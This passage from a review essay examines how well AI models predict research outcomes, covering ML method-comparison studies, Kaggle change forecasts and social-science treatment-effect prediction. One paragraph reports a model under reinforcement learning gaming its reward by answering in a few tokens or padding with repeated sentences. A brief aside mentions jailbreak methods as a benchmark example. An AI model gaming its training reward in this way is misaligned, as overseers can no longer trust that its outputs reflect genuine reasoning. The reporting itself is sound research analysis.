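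Nobody has carried out the projects, so some of the labels may also be wrong. If so, a good judge should score higher on pairs where other experts agree with the label. The other raters mostly agreed with the label on 63 pairs and mostly disagreed on 16, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Fable 5 scored 64% on the first group and 56% on the second, and Kimi K3 scored 57% and 56%.

An informal trial by Baig and colleagues gives another reason to doubt quick expert opinions. In December 2025 they entered two model-written proposals in the fellowship's real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The selectors are researchers who choose projects professionally, and they may have been right to rank the second proposal in the middle. Baig and colleagues attribute the result partly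 to models' ability to write good proposals and partly to how little a review of up to 30 minutes can detect.

In online discussion of the results, one reader also objected that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. That figure is correct, since they spent 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion on 15 proposals. The reader argued that neither the raters nor the models, which wrote short answers and couldn't search the web, had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The share of disagreements caused by misreading suggests that haste did affect the labels.

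Another reader complained that the humans could discuss their judgments while the models could not. An author replied that raising a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to give it extra resources than setting up a debate, and that a capable model should use the extra thinking better. But he accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Most models did not consistently improve when they thought longer, which is also a partial answer to the objection about time. It doesn't cover web search, which could matter a good deal for judging novelty.

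Results on a related test suggest that models' scores depend on the choice of task and the quality of the labels. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't practically answer. In the largest, models rate arguments against a stated position, on topics such as philosophy and AI risk, and their ratings are compared with experts'. Opus 5, which is near chance on TASTE, leads the index at 73.6, where 0 is random guessing and about 91 is the estimated ceiling. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024.

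One researcher rated nearly all of the arguments in that test, which should make the labels more consistent. Four to six people rated a validation set of roughly 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours, or about nine minutes per argument, compared with four minutes per proposal in TASTE. Judging a written argument may also be easier than judging a project, which requires guessing how experiments will turn out.

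### Newer models

The most recent model with a TASTE score is Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026. No score appears to be public for later models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and related tests give mixed evidence about them. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same result, but it could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a judge in TASTE gets no such feedback.

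In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) ran a test closer to choosing between proposals. Six models, including all three of the newer ones, each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three model auditors judged which were most valuable. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did so more often than the experiment each model had written down first.

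## Predicting which machine-learning method will perform better

Nobody carried out the safety projects in TASTE, but in much of machine learning an experiment can settle which of two ideas is better. A judge reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which will score higher. The goal is usually to do well on one or more benchmarks. For example, the judge might read about two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules and predict which succeeds more often.

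### Pairs from published papers

Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract methods and results from papers at conferences on language processing, computer vision, robotics and general machine learning. The model summarised each method without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the researchers had the model summarise each rival method from its own paper. The dataset has 6,000 pairs of methods for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

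The system combines a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with an agent that searches the literature. The agent writes a query and retrieves 15 papers published before June 2024. A model then summarises each paper in relation to the query, discards the irrelevant ones and decides whether to search again. At least one method in every test pair is new, so the agent can't look up the comparison itself. Instead, it searches for similar methods and for studies of the new method's components.

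Papers helped GPT-4.1 only when it received summaries of their full text. On 600 test pairs, its order-swap score was 42.0% without any papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with full-text summaries. With abstracts alone, the model leaned towards the older method.

On the full test set, GPT-4.1 with retrieval scored about 52%. Fine-tuning it on the training pairs raised this to 77.0%. The same training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. They also take GPT-3.5 Turbo's small gain as a sign that the data contain no easy shortcuts, which a weaker model would also have learned.

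### Why training on the model's own reasoning failed

The version that reached 77.0% accuracy learned to output only the winner. Wen and colleagues also tried to teach the model to reason first. They had GPT-4.1 write several explanations for each training pair, discarded those that ended in the wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Accuracy was 48.0% when they picked one of the remaining explanations at random and 47.8% when a model picked it, both lower than the untrained model's accuracy.

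Filtering explanations by whether they reach the right answer works in mathematics, where a bad argument seldom arrives at the right number. But when a question has only two possible answers, bad arguments often reach the right one by chance. Suppose a model can identify the winner in 10 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 90. It will get about 55 right, 45 of them by luck. The filter keeps all 55 explanations, so about four fifths of the training material is unsound reasoning. This fits the researchers' suspicion that explanations from a model near chance are of little use for training.

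### Experts and unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues compared the system with people on 45 language-processing pairs covering five topics, recruiting five researchers per topic. About two thirds of the 25 researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The system was right on 64.4% of pairs, versus 48.9% for the majority vote of each topic's five researchers and 60.0% for the best-scoring researcher on each topic.

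The majority got 22 pairs right, the best experts 27 and the system 29. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. Order-swap scoring doesn't explain the lead, because it applied only to the system and made its test stricter.

The human scores are weak evidence of how good experts are at this task. Wen and colleagues chose the best expert for each topic using results on the same pairs they were scored on. If five people each guessed independently on nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%, so the best experts' 60.0% is no sign of skill. The experts also agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each vote counts towards its own majority, so five people guessing at random would agree with theirs about 69% of the time. The experts did share some opinions beyond chance, yet their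 pooled vote was no better than a coin flip. They may have wrongly favoured mathematical complexity. On pairs where the more mathematical method lost, people were often misled and the system was not.

The system's accuracy fell from 77% to 64.4% on the 45 pairs. If these had been chosen at random, a system with 77% accuracy would score this low only about 4% of the time. Wen and colleagues call the pairs a challenging subset, and their difficulty probably accounts for part of the fall. If the pairs were hard because their results were surprising, this would also have pushed the experts' accuracy down towards chance.

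Testing on unpublished work ensures that the model has not already read the answer. Wen and colleagues used 35 new prompting methods from Si and colleagues, which had taken an average of 103 hours each to carry out. They paired each method with its baseline, the standard method it was meant to improve on, and dropped the ties. The system was right on 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Someone guessing at random, but giving the same answer whichever method in a pair came first, would do at least as well about one time in twelve. The system should also be compared with a rule that always picks the baseline, because new ideas often fail.

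### Checks for shortcuts

Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a judge could do well just by spotting which method is new. Wen and colleagues tested whether their system relied on this by comparing its accuracy when the newer method won and when the older one did, and found little difference. The system did slightly better when the winning method had the longer description. Adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods had little effect.

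They then used a language model to look for other shortcuts. It compared the methods the system preferred with those it rejected and proposed 500 differences, of which 289 could be tested. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the better-performing method had the feature and on 68.5% when the other method had it. For 34 of the features, the second figure was below 62%. One of the strongest shortcuts was the system's tendency to favour methods designed for a particular task.

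A 13-point gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove that the system relies on superficial cues. A specialised method may perform better because it suits its benchmark, in which case favouring it is good judgment. Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that the system uses spurious features.

### A small model trained on leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes its pairs of methods from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks until it shut down. Each pair is compared on a single benchmark, so a method can win on one benchmark and lose on another. The paper sorts 11,488 pairs by the gap between the two scores. The scores are about one standard deviation apart in hard pairs, two in medium pairs and three in easy pairs.

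Qwen3-8B is an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small enough for a university laboratory to run. Before training on this task, it scored 20.1% under order-swap scoring, where random guessing averages 25%. After training on the winners of 10,619 pairs, it scored 77.1% on the 869 test pairs. GPT-5, which was not trained on the task, scored 61.1%.

The trained model scored 70.9% on hard pairs and about 85% on medium and easy ones, as expected from a judge that can detect real differences. GPT-5 did no better as the gap between methods widened, scoring 61.9% on hard pairs and 56.0% on easy ones, though only 91 pairs were easy.

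Mule and colleagues also trained the model to explain its choice. They first fine-tuned it on explanations that papers' authors had given for why one method beat the other, covering 170 pairs. With this step alone, accuracy was just 37.5%, consistent with the failure of reasoning data in the earlier study. They then used reinforcement learning, giving 3 points for naming the right winner, minus 3 for naming the wrong one, and small rewards for following the required format. Accuracy rose to 71.35%, and the explanations stayed coherent.

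When they skipped the written explanations and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model learned to earn the reward without reasoning, eventually answering in nine tokens (words or pieces of words). After they added a penalty for short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict. This version still scored 72.7%, slightly more than the one that reasoned coherently. So the explanations didn't improve accuracy, and placing them before the verdict doesn't show that the verdict depends on them.

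### What works or what wins leaderboards

Entries on a leaderboard come from different papers and may differ in model size, training data and computing budget as well as in method. Wen and colleagues compared methods only within a paper to avoid this problem. A judge trained on leaderboards can learn which kinds of system tend to rank near the top, and one strong pattern is that newer systems beat older ones.

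In the test by Mule and colleagues, the newer method won 72% of the pairs in which the two methods came from different years. A rule that always picked the newer method would score between 61% and 67% on the whole test, depending on how it guessed on same-year pairs, which is at least as good as GPT-5. The descriptions leave out dates, but a model can often infer a method's age from the techniques it uses.

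The results for each kind of pair show how much the trained models rely on age, length and wording.

| Test pairs | Share of test | Trained on winners only | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Newer method won | 55% | 84.9% | 78.2% |
| Older method won | 21% | 69.7% | 60.5% |
| Both from the same year | 23% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Longer description won | 52% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
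| Shorter description won | 48% | 75.8% | 64.7% |
| All pairs, winner's description paraphrased | 100% | 80.4% | 68.4% |

Both models favour newer methods, and the one that reasons also favours longer descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions has little effect. The model trained on winners doesn't rely on age alone, though. It is right on 69.7% of the pairs where the older method won, all of which it would get wrong if it always chose the newer method. Same-year pairs are the fairest measure because age can't help there. The model scores 65.4% on these, which shows real skill but is well below the headline figure.

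Mule and colleagues split the methods within each period instead of by date, so the model trained on work from the same years as the test. Qwen3-8B's earlier training data may also have included many of the papers. Mule and colleagues argue that recall can't explain the results because the model did so badly before fine-tuning. This is only partly convincing, since fine-tuning can also teach a model to use information from its earlier training. On 52 pairs from other fields, with every paper from 2025 or later, the reasoning model got 30 right, the model trained on winners got 28 and GPT-5 got 25.

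Transfer to other fields was weak. Mule and colleagues collected 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. Counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders, the model trained on winners scored 45.7%, the best variant 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%. Mule and colleagues present this as non-trivial generalisation because the untrained model scored 3.6%, but that score was so low mostly because the untrained model changed its answer with the order. On the original test, the trained models gave the same verdict in both orders on more than 85% of pairs. If they were as consistent here, the model trained on winners would average at most about 53% over the two orders and the best variant about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new pairs were also harder, since they included near-ties.

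The models did better on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, which cover several areas of AI and compare methods within a paper. The model trained on winners scored 63.4% and the best variant 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% scored by GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% on that kind of pair. A small model that had not been trained on such pairs did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been trained on 6,000 of them. That weakens the argument that GPT-3.5 Turbo's small gain ruled out shortcuts.

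These models have probably learned some of what makes language-processing methods work, along with which kinds of methods have usually performed best. Knowing what has usually performed best is useful for ranking routine proposals, but it would mislead a judge about an unusual idea or in a field with different trends.

### Tests with models from late 2026

No model from late 2026 appears to have a public score on either set of pairs. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five late-2026 models on a related task. They started with working solutions to eight past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The researchers dropped 19 changes, mostly because of failed runs. They then gave each of the five models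 the current code, its score and the proposed change, and asked it to predict the new score.

They measured success by R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
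| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

Roughly 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting a decline would be right at most 57% of the time. All five models beat that without any training on the task, and Opus 5.5 beat it by a wide margin. Their success varied a lot between competitions. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 in the competition on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 in the one on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

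Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For example, when the actual change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But even a sensible forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate large changes. Someone using the predictions needs to know the average actual change for a given prediction, which is R² divided by the slope that the researchers report. The last column of the table shows this figure. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

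Individual cases give mixed evidence about the models' judgment. In one competition, models had to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and one proposal added a column showing whether the giver's name was known. That column nearly reveals whether the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge gain, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. In the dog-breed competition, GPT-6 Astra proposed increasing a penalty on large model weights tenfold, intending to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also expected a large decline, but the score improved substantially.

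These competitions are old and widely discussed online, so the models may know what worked in them. The researchers ran each change only once, so they can't tell how much of the remaining error is noise. The models also saw the code for each change, whereas a judge of research proposals would see only the plan. The three strongest models did worse without the code.

Choosing between two complete programs seems to be harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compiled 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 26 similar tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, while a rule that favoured the more complex program got 50.8%. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also showed models the scores of earlier attempts and discarded near-ties.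 GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 64.7% to 67.4% of the time. The two sets of pairs differ too much to attribute the higher figures to better models.

Thinking for longer helps some models on these tests, unlike in the earlier attempt to train on reasoning. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's accuracy on a smaller set of pairs was 61.3% with reasoning and 55.9% without it. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning level to 0.49 at the highest, but the two weakest models in that study gained nothing. Reasoning seems to help once a model has some knowledge to reason from.

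Giving a model records of earlier experiments can improve its predictions more than raising its reasoning effort. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the effect of changes to how language models are trained or run. Claude Opus 5's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the results across five settings, which rose to 0.77 when the prompt included records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

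Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. They can also be misleading. One proposal was to train a small language model with a variant of Muon, a training algorithm that had usually improved results elsewhere. A simple statistical method that copied the results of similar experiments predicted a gain. But the model already used Muon, so the variant made it worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

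Small trial runs also help predict which method will perform better. Foster and colleagues let an agent spend five minutes testing the candidate programs on a single GPU, usually with less data or fewer training rounds. The agent's predictions were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.4% for the best combination of three models that only read the code. Four hours of testing raised the agent's accuracy to 84.0%.

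Some models can identify the effects of particular design choices. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models two training runs and the settings behind them, and asked which settings had produced which run. Five of nine models were right more than 80% of the time, and three were at chance. In a separate set of runs, one code change took effect only after the part of the run that the models could see. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, but all the pairs came from a single group of related runs. No model could reliably predict which runs would fail.

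## Predicting the results of behavioural and social experiments

Experiments on people take longer and cost more than machine learning experiments, which anyone with the hardware can rerun. To find out whether a reminder letter makes people pay their taxes, a researcher has to recruit thousands of taxpayers, send the letter to a random half and wait. A model that could predict the outcome would let researchers drop the letters that won't work before running a trial. In tests of this ability, the reference label is the treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to the measured outcome compared with a control group. A model can predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size badly wrong.

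### Two ways to ask for an effect

The simpler method is to describe the experiment to the model and ask how large the effect will be. The other is to have the model play the participants. The researcher writes profiles of imaginary people, has the model answer as each one after reading the control or treatment materials, and subtracts the mean control response from the mean treatment response, as in a real experiment.

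Suppose a survey asks people how likely they are to get a flu vaccine, from 0 to 100, and half of them first read that the vaccine is free. The model answers as four invented people, once in each condition. (A real test would use far more of them.)

| Simulated participant | Control | Told the vaccine is free |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, 34, Democrat | 80 | 84 |
| Retired mechanic, 61, Republican | 30 | 38 |
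| Student, 22, independent | 55 | 69 |
| Shop owner, 47, Republican | 35 | 45 |
| Mean | 50 | 59 |

The predicted effect is 9 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers. If real people's answers have an SD of 30 points, the predicted effect is 0.30 SD.

With simulation, the researcher can break answers down by age or party, which a single number doesn't allow. But simulation also adds its own errors. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that several comparisons have found simulated answers vary less than real ones. If the simulated answers in the example had an SD of only 15 points, dividing by that SD would turn the same 9 points into 0.60 SD.

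A 2024 project, *Automated Social Science*, compared asking an AI model to predict results directly with having it simulate the people involved, in four social situations including an auction. Asked directly, the model was good at predicting the direction of effects in its own simulations, but it could not reliably predict their size. Its direct guesses of auction prices were also inaccurate, while the simulated prices closely followed auction theory. This suggests that simulation can draw out knowledge that direct questions miss. But the effects came from simulated people, so the comparison doesn't show which method better predicts how real people behave.

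### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested simulated participants in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in July. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

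Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, which is several generations behind the frontier models of late 2026. They gave it each study's materials and answer scales, along with profiles that listed age, sex, education, ethnicity, party and political outlook, and calculated the effects from its simulated answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Contamination doesn't seem to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that hadn't been published or posted by GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. Prominent open models also did well.

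However, the predicted effects were too large. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says they were about twice the actual size. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, adds that human forecasters also overestimated the effects.

Predictions correlated less strongly with the results of a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome at once, such as twenty different messages meant to increase vaccination. Part of the drop may come from this design, because interventions with the same goal tend to have similar effects. A narrow range of effects lowers the correlation, as it did for the review scores of accepted conference papers. According to taz, the megastudies also involved field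 experiments, which measure what people do. These may be harder for a language model to predict than survey experiments, in which people read a text and answer questions about it, much as the model does.

The megastudies are the more relevant test for someone choosing among research ideas, because researchers often have to choose among twenty messages about vaccines but seldom between a message about vaccines and one about taxes.

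Ashokkumar and colleagues also looked at practical uses, including pilot testing, selecting interventions and finding published effects that need replicating. According to Bickley, averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though sometimes higher for white and Republican samples. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a harmful use by asking GPT-4 which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to rank existing ones.

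Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found similar skill in an earlier paper, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, in which GPT-4 forecast the results of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

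### Good correlation, wrong size

Correlation ignores scale, so a forecaster can score perfectly while getting every effect size wrong. If the real effects in four studies are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the forecaster predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is exactly 1. Yet the forecasts miss by 2.5 points on average, the same average error as predicting no effect every time. Any forecaster who doubles every effect will also have the same average error as one who always predicts no effect.

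Correlation can also be high when a forecaster knows little more than the direction of each effect. Suppose the real effects of four treatments are +4, +2, −2 and −4, and the forecaster predicts +6 for each treatment that helps and −6 for each that harms. The correlation is 0.95, but the forecaster can't tell which of the two helpful treatments is better.

A researcher can use past studies with known results to correct a model's consistent overestimates. Suppose a model predicted effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 SD in three past studies, and the real effects were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.20. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of about 0.5, so the researcher would cut a new prediction of 0.30 to about 0.15. Hullman and colleagues describe the same kind of correction for individual answers, using a line fitted to people's real answers and the model's predictions of them.

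The correction matters most when planning a study. A researcher needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD, and about 700 per group for an effect of 0.15 SD. Someone who trusted the uncorrected figure and recruited 175 per group would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the real effect.

Rescaling can't improve the ranking of ideas, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Rescaling also assumes that the new study resembles the old ones. A factor learned from American survey experiments could be quite wrong for a job-training programme in Kenya.

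The cause of the inflation is unclear. Models may have learned it from published research, where effects are often exaggerated. In the replication programme SCORE, new studies found effects that were on average less than half as large as the originals. Another possible cause is that simulated participants process every word of a message, while many real participants skim it.

### Direction only, in field experiments

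In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested models on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on topics such as hiring discrimination, school incentives and household finance. Claude 3 Opus extracted 1,261 usable conclusions and wrote two false versions of each, one with the direction reversed and one saying there was no relationship. For example, if the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions would be that they increase it or don't affect it. A GPT model then read the experiment's design and tried to pick the true conclusion from the three.

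Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted results correctly 78% of the time when it first listed the factors that mattered, and 75% when it answered straight away. Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline is too low because journals prefer to publish experiments that found something. Someone who guessed at random but never picked "no relationship" would score close to 50%, and someone who always assumed that the intervention worked as intended would probably do better. Chen and colleagues don't compare GPT-4o with these rules.

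GPT-4o answered each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so taking the majority answer wouldn't help with most of its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is thin. Topic alone had no significant effect on accuracy, and they found a pattern only when they combined topic with whether the conclusion was positive or negative. For GPT-4o's best setup, the whole analysis explains less than 2% of the variation in accuracy and is not statistically significant.

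Contamination is a bigger problem for the 78% figure. Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-4o didn't rely on memory, since it did best on papers from 2024 and its training data ended in October 2023. But the model may have seen many of the 2024 results in earlier drafts. The study also drops the size of every effect, so "job training increases income by 30%" becomes "job training increases income".

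### Economics trials with unseen results

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) deals with both problems. Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, searched two public registries for studies whose plans were available in advance and whose results first came out in 2026. Because some results had leaked earlier through seminar abstracts, presentation slides and press interviews, Vivalt also checked for leaks and dropped any paper that had one. That left 39 papers, 37 of them on randomised experiments.

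Claude Opus 5 turned each plan into forecasting questions without seeing the results, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. Vivalt matched the questions to the numbers in the papers, which produced 3,068 forecasting targets. Many matches were too loose, because papers often report something slightly different from what was in the plan. The main analysis uses 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

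Six models forecast the effects directly, without simulated participants or web access. Each model forecast only results released after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or about one point on an exam where scores have an SD of 20 points.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the effects themselves are small, so always predicting zero wouldn't be far off either. Vivalt compares the models with this rule and with another that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The table reports the mean squared error, which gives large misses much more weight, so one miss of 0.4 SD counts as much as sixteen misses of 0.1 SD.

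The second column corrects for noise in the trials. If the true effect is 0.10 SD and a trial happens to report 0.16, a forecaster who predicted the true effect exactly would still miss the reported figure by 0.06. Vivalt subtracts the expected size of such misses for the 538 questions, from 19 papers, where the papers give enough information.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | With trial noise removed |
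|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's squared error is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 62% lower once the noise is removed. The models can clearly predict, in part, which interventions work and by how much, but their errors are still large. Taking the square roots gives a typical effect of 0.20 SD and a typical error for Astra of 0.15 SD.

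The five best models are practically tied. When Vivalt ran the same requests again, Fable 5's error on a larger set of 32 papers fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296, a bigger change than the gap between first and fifth place here. The only large difference is between GPT-5.1 and the rest, though Vivalt suggests that more capable models forecast better.

These forecasts also have little of the inflation seen when GPT-4 simulated participants. For Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the line fitted through forecasts and results has a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 is ideal. The improvement could come from newer models, from asking for forecasts directly or from the different kind of study, but nobody has varied these one at a time on the same experiments.

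The models also gave a range for each effect that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and for GPT-5.1 it did so 65.3% of the time. Results with wider ranges were also harder to predict. By contrast, GPT-5.5 was extremely overconfident when it sorted management pitches into journal tiers. A model's estimates of its own uncertainty may therefore be reliable for measurable effects but not for judgments of quality.

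Vivalt checked for leakage by removing the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample. The models still beat the average of the other papers. Some plans also contained results from small pilot studies, which are legitimate evidence but make the task easier. Dropping three such papers cut Astra's sample from 862 questions to 251, but Astra still did much better than both simple rules (0.023 against 0.038 and 0.044).

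The comparison with earlier research is less certain. Vivalt used an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes and predicted each study's effect from other studies of the same programme and outcome. The squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the older effects were larger, and after Vivalt scaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035, against Astra's 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance.

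Vivalt included only studies with detailed plans, and longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. A student's half-page idea would give the model less information. No human experts forecast the same effects, so Vivalt's study can't show that the models beat economists.

Vivalt also asks what researchers gain from studies whose results a model can already predict, and suggests putting more effort into questions where the forecasts are uncertain, especially if the answer could change a policy. A company looking for the best reminder letter should still test the letters with the largest predicted effects, but a scientist may learn more from the experiment with the most uncertain forecast.

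### Training on past experiments

None of these models had extra training on experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose, SocSci210, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments with open data. They fine-tuned models to predict individual people's answers. They report that on studies the models had never seen, the best one, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of people's answers 36% more closely than it did before fine-tuning.

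A model that matches how people's answers are distributed is useful for simulating surveys, but it can still predict treatment effects inaccurately. Suppose the real averages on a 100-point scale are 50 in the control group and 54 in the treatment group, and a model predicts 47 and 57. Each prediction is only three points off, but the predicted effect is 10 points when the real one is 4. This makes small experimental effects hard to predict, even for a model that describes people well.

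### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Some researchers want to use simulated participants in place of real ones and report the results as findings about people. Hullman and colleagues argue against this. Researchers usually justify it by saying that a model reproduced some known human results, so they can trust it on similar questions. Hullman and colleagues say this works only if the test questions were not in the model's training data, which outsiders can't check for most commercial models, and if the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing.

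The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose Democrats give a charity $20 on average and Republicans give $21. A model that predicts $21 for Democrats and $20 for Republicans has an average error of zero but gets the difference backwards. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but the resulting estimate was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

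Simulations can also produce effects that the human experiments didn't find. *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2025) repeated 156 published experiments on simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues report that, across several models, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that the effect is real.

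Large simulated samples make this worse. A researcher can simulate 10,000 people per group at little cost. If their answers have an SD of 15 points, a one-point difference between groups is nearly five standard errors from zero. A small quirk in how the model reacts to the wording of a message would then look like a well-supported finding.

In the same replications, models did worse on interactions and sensitive topics. An earlier version with GPT-4, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, for example when a message persuades young people and annoys older ones. The share of main effects reproduced also fell from 77% to 42% in studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

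Stereotyping may contribute to both failures. Hullman and colleagues describe research in which a model told to answer as a member of a group sounded more like an outsider's idea of that group than like its members. Averages over a whole population can hide such errors, but they show up in studies of how groups differ. Interactions are also often smaller than main effects, which makes them harder to predict by any method.

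A more ambitious approach gives the model a person's past survey answers or interviews and has it act as that person's "digital twin". The evidence is mixed. In one project that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed 1,000 people and simulated each one. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports on a new study that found that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are based on. Predicting a treatment effect doesn't require accurate digital twins, since errors about individuals can cancel out in the average.

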